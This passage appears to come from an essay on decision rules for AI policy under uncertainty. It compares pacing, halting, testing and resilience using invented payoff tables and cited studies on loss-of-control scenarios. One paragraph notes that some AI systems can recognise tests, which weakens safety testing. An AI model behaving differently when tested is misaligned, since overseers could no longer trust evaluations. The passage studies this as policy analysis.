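Now suppose that a less careful rival would take the lead if one country paced its developers. Pacing might then have a payoff of −1,200 in the dangerous case, because the world would still get dangerous AI, but from people who took fewer precautions. Under maximin, unrestricted development is now the better choice, because its worst payoff is −1,000 and pacing's is −1,200. Pacing is also now worse in both states, so minimax regret favors unrestricted development too, and even someone certain that AI is dangerous should oppose pacing on these payoffs.

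Nobody knows for sure what a rival would do, so one could treat its behaviour as another uncertain state.

| | AI is safe | Dangerous, and the rival holds back | Dangerous, and the rival takes the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted development | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Paced development | 70 | −200 | −1,200 |

The two rules now give different answers. Maximin favours unrestricted development because its worst outcome is −1,000 instead of −1,200. Minimax regret favours pacing, which can do at most 200 worse than the alternative, while unrestricted development can do 800 worse. With a 25% credence in danger, expected value favours pacing if the rival's chance of taking the lead is below 71%.

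These rules therefore move the dispute from the probability of danger to the payoffs and the list of states. That is some progress, because officials can gather evidence now about how far behind a rival is and whether it would sign a treaty. But the decision still isn't neutral, because somebody who wants a particular answer can get it by choosing the payoffs.

Extreme payoffs can also make the probability almost irrelevant. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* compares some arguments about extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God is to exist. If extinction counts as the loss of everyone who might ever live, its payoff is enormously negative. Changing −1,000 to −1,000,000 in the original table lowers the probability at which pacing becomes worthwhile from 3.6% to 0.003%.

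### Robust decision making

Real policies have more than two possible outcomes. Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making to search a large number of futures by computer. It works roughly as follows:

1. Planners list the available policies, their goals and the quantities they are unsure about, and build a model that connects them.
2. A computer runs each policy through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with different values for the uncertain quantities.
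3. A search program looks for conditions that a policy's failures have in common.
4. Planners revise the policies to deal with those conditions, add new ones and run the model again. They also look for futures outside the original sample that would overturn the result.
5. Decision makers compare the remaining policies, knowing where each one fails.

The revision step matters because the best policy may not be on the first list. In the flood-wall example in *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* (British Society for the Philosophy of Science), early results might suggest an arrangement of walls that nobody had considered.

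David Robalino and Robert Lempert applied the method to climate policy in 2000, asking when a government should subsidise energy-saving technology as well as tax carbon. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes how Robalino and Lempert compared a tax, a subsidy and both together. They simulated a population of energy users who differed from one another and whose choices affected the economy. There were too many possible combinations of inputs to run them all, so a search algorithm selected 1,611 plausible ones. They then found the five inputs that mattered most to the decision, varied those and measured each strategy's regret.

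The combined strategy could beat the tax alone if energy users had different preferences and either new technologies became more efficient as production grew or people learned about them by adopting them. Robalino and Lempert also mapped the result against the probability of severe climate damage and the probability that the economy breaks the standard assumptions about learning and scale. The combined strategy was better when both probabilities were moderate or large. A minister could therefore choose without exact figures for either, by judging whether they fell in the range that favored the combined strategy.

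A newer climate study, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), combines probabilities with regret. It considers 100 model structures for the economy and climate. For each one, the researchers found the best policy by averaging over uncertain inputs, which gave 100 candidates. They had no agreed probabilities for the structures, so they chose the candidate with the smallest maximum regret across the 100 structures. This favoured faster cuts in emissions.

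### Attempts to apply it to AI

Climate researchers have models that estimate how a tax affects emissions and how emissions affect temperature. Nobody has a comparable model of how a safety rule changes the chance of losing control of AI. Recent attempts to use these methods for AI therefore rely on people's judgements where the climate studies used simulations.

Mengesha and colleagues asked which abilities a government would need in an AI crisis. They considered four kinds of threat: concentration of power, loss of control, and AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks. For each threat, they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm was intended, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. They did this to avoid the bias of an American planning exercise in which 12 of 15 scenarios involved terrorism. They then rated each ability on whether it would apply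 in each scenario, whether officials could use it in time, whether anything else could replace it, how well it would work, and what harm it might do.

Five decision rules ranked the measures in nearly the same order. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under almost all of them. The exception was a rule that counted only measures able to stop a crisis. Under that rule, containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32% of scenarios, the highest share, while mobilising institutions qualified in 4%.

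If the agreement holds up, a government could start preparing before it had settled its attitude to risk. The evidence so far is thin, since the team rated only 13 of 65 abilities, and none more than twice. All five rules also used the same ratings, so a mistake in them would affect every ranking. The finding that 12 of the 13 abilities had no substitute in some loss-of-control scenarios deserves more study. If each of the 12 independently had a 90% chance of working, the chance of all of them working would be only 28%.

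Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes a public registry of planned responses. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each state in advance what would make them act in a given scenario, what they would do and what resources they would commit. They might also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act. The registry could reveal that two organisations were each relying on the other. But an organisation that prepares uses its own resources while everyone shares the benefit, and companies may prefer to keep their plans vague.

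*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) addresses the earlier problem of whether decision makers understand the case. Its method requires them to show that they can explain, challenge and revise the argument for safety, and to list what they don't understand. The team tried the method on a fictional robotics company and on Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They also designed tests of understanding but have not yet tried them on decision makers.

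### Can robust satisficing avoid probabilities?

Mogensen and Thorstad asked why policymakers should choose a policy that is good enough in many possible futures rather than one that is best in many. Thorstad has estimated the risk from AI at one in five million.

One approach treats the choice as an election in which each credence in the set is a voter. Under a rule from the management scholar Martin Starr, each voter backs the option with the highest expected value by its own probabilities, and the option with the most votes wins. Because this is plurality voting, similar options can split the vote. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a combined tax and subsidy and 40% prefer a tax alone. The combined policy wins, but if it is offered in two versions and its supporters divide equally, each version gets 30% and the tax alone wins.

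Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, where voters support every option they find acceptable. If an option is split into two similar versions, supporters of one would mostly accept the other, so the split does not reduce support for either. This matters for policy because planners can divide any option into as many versions as they like. For example, a six-month delay and a seven-month delay should not both lose to another option because they divided the same supporters.

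The argument works only if "acceptable" means reaching a fixed level. Many users of robust decision making define it by regret instead, which depends on what other options are available. In the original table, pacing has the lowest maximum regret, so it is the minimax regret choice. If we add a reckless option with a value of 1,000 if AI is safe and −2,000 if it is dangerous, the maximum regrets become 900 for unrestricted development, 930 for pacing and 1,800 for the reckless option. The choice then changes from pacing to unrestricted development, even though the added option has the highest maximum regret. Mogensen and Thorstad add that when nothing could have prevented a disaster, regret is zero but the outcome is still a disaster. They don't claim to have settled the matter, since some other voting method might be better than both.

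Bayesians object, more basically, that saying one policy works in more futures than another requires counting futures, and counting them equally is much like giving them equal probability. Counting credences raises the same problem. Under Starr's rule, pacing is best for every credence from 3.6% to 25%. That is 87% of the range from 0.4% to 25% if every percentage point counts equally. If every doubling of the risk counts equally, it is only 47%, and unrestricted development is best over more of the range.

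Assigning weights to credences may produce the single number the method was supposed to avoid. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that someone who thinks the correct probability is equally likely to be 0.4% or 25%, with a 50% chance of each, has an overall credence of 12.7%.

Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the credences in the set need not be competing estimates of one correct probability. If thin evidence justifies only a range of credences, none of them is the true one, so a credence's weight isn't its probability of being true. They admit that this reply doesn't work for futures, because exactly one future will happen. Most robust decision making counts futures, so the objection still applies to most of it.

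Even rules that ignore the number of futures depend on which futures are included. Maximin would reject pacing if someone added a future in which slower AI left humanity without a cure for a deadly plague, with a payoff of −5,000. Leaving that future out treats it as too improbable to matter, so the objection that probabilities enter somewhere is right. But a robust decision analysis can still be useful if it reports the conditions under which each policy fails, because readers can then apply their own probabilities. The 3.6% threshold lets them do this for the original table.

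Satisficing is sometimes less sensitive to how one counts credences. If a policy is acceptable when its expected value is at least zero, pacing is acceptable at every credence up to 26%, which covers the whole range, while unrestricted development is acceptable only up to 9%. Pacing is therefore acceptable over more of the range by either way of counting.

There is little direct evidence that the method leads to better long-term decisions. Researchers have studied how people use its tools, but the policies it is meant for take decades to show their effects.

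### Resilience, triggers and precaution

Governments have options besides restricting development or leaving it alone, so the next table adds three policies to the earlier two, again with invented payoffs. The first spends 5 units on defences that halve the damage from dangerous AI. The second spends 5 units on tests that detect danger 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm, and it paces development only if the tests detect danger. The third is a complete halt, which has a payoff of 0 whether or not AI would have been dangerous. The last column shows the largest gap between each policy's expected value and that of the best policy, for any credence between 0.4% and 25%.

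| Policy | Expected value at 0.4% | Expected value at 25% | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted development | 95.6 | −175 | 177.5 |
| Unrestricted, with defences | 92.6 | −55 | 57.5 |
| Tests, then pacing if they find danger | 93.2 | −20 | 22.5 |
| Paced development | 68.9 | 2.5 | 26.7 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 95.6 |

Narayanan and Kapoor favour strengthening defences. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they define resilience as the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. After computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage, people improved software, tested it automatically and paid outsiders to report flaws, rather than restricting access to the internet. Companies can screen orders for synthetic DNA to help prevent biological attacks, whether or not the attacker used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that keeping dangerous AI out of circulation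 relies on a single barrier, and that freely available models are only months behind the best ones.

People who reject Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasts can still accept their advice to build resilience. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that they may be right about policy precisely because they are wrong about AI, since a country facing an extraordinary technology must not slow its defences. But resilience needs many agencies, companies and hospitals to act, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the American government has been bad at organising this. It also works only if people survive the first serious failure and can learn from it. If an AI system could take control at the first attempt, defences against ordinary hackers would do little to reduce the damage.

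Triggers, the signs that should make planners reconsider, are central to RAND's advice. Sarma and colleagues suggest, as one trigger, AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own. They would wait to help workers until AI has measurable effects on jobs, but they want governments to prepare programs such as retraining and unemployment insurance years earlier. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal from the legal research group LawAI, similarly argues that governments should build expertise now because they can't do so quickly once transformative AI exists.

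Testing has the smallest shortfall in the table, but that depends on how well the tests detect danger. If they detect it only half the time, the shortfall rises from 22.5 to 82.5, and pacing becomes the safer choice. This is a serious worry because some AI systems can recognise tests. Uncertainty about thresholds also makes it harder for countries to cooperate. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate policy, in which players had to contribute enough money together to avoid a disaster. Cooperation collapsed when they didn't know how much was enough. Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the preparations they recommend would come too late on the shortest timelines.

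Precaution means acting before anyone has demonstrated the harm. Its supporters argue that a government can lift a restriction that proves unnecessary but can't undo extinction. Sarma and colleagues warn that this reasoning can justify almost any amount of spending on safety. The harms of too much caution, such as research that never happens or rules that only large companies can afford to follow, are also harder to see than those of a disaster.

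The strongest form of precaution is a halt to the development of more capable AI. Some advocates would enforce it through an international limit on the computation used to train a system. With the payoffs in the table, a halt has a higher expected value than pacing once the probability of danger passes 26%. Soares puts the chance of ruin above 90%, so the choice is easy for him. A halt is also the best option under maximin and minimax regret, whatever the probability.

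That result assumes that the halt holds. If it broke down and a secret project built dangerous AI, the payoff might be −1,200 instead of 0, and both rules would again favour pacing. A halt that binds every developer would remove the rival that makes pacing backfire, which is why its advocates want a treaty instead of action by one country. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments could enforce one. They argue that nuclear treaties work partly because weapons need enriched uranium, whereas the techniques for building AI are widely known. Advocates can answer that the largest training runs still need enormous numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors could count. But a discovery that greatly reduced the computation needed for training would weaken that check, so a treaty would need a way to lower its computation limit as methods improved.
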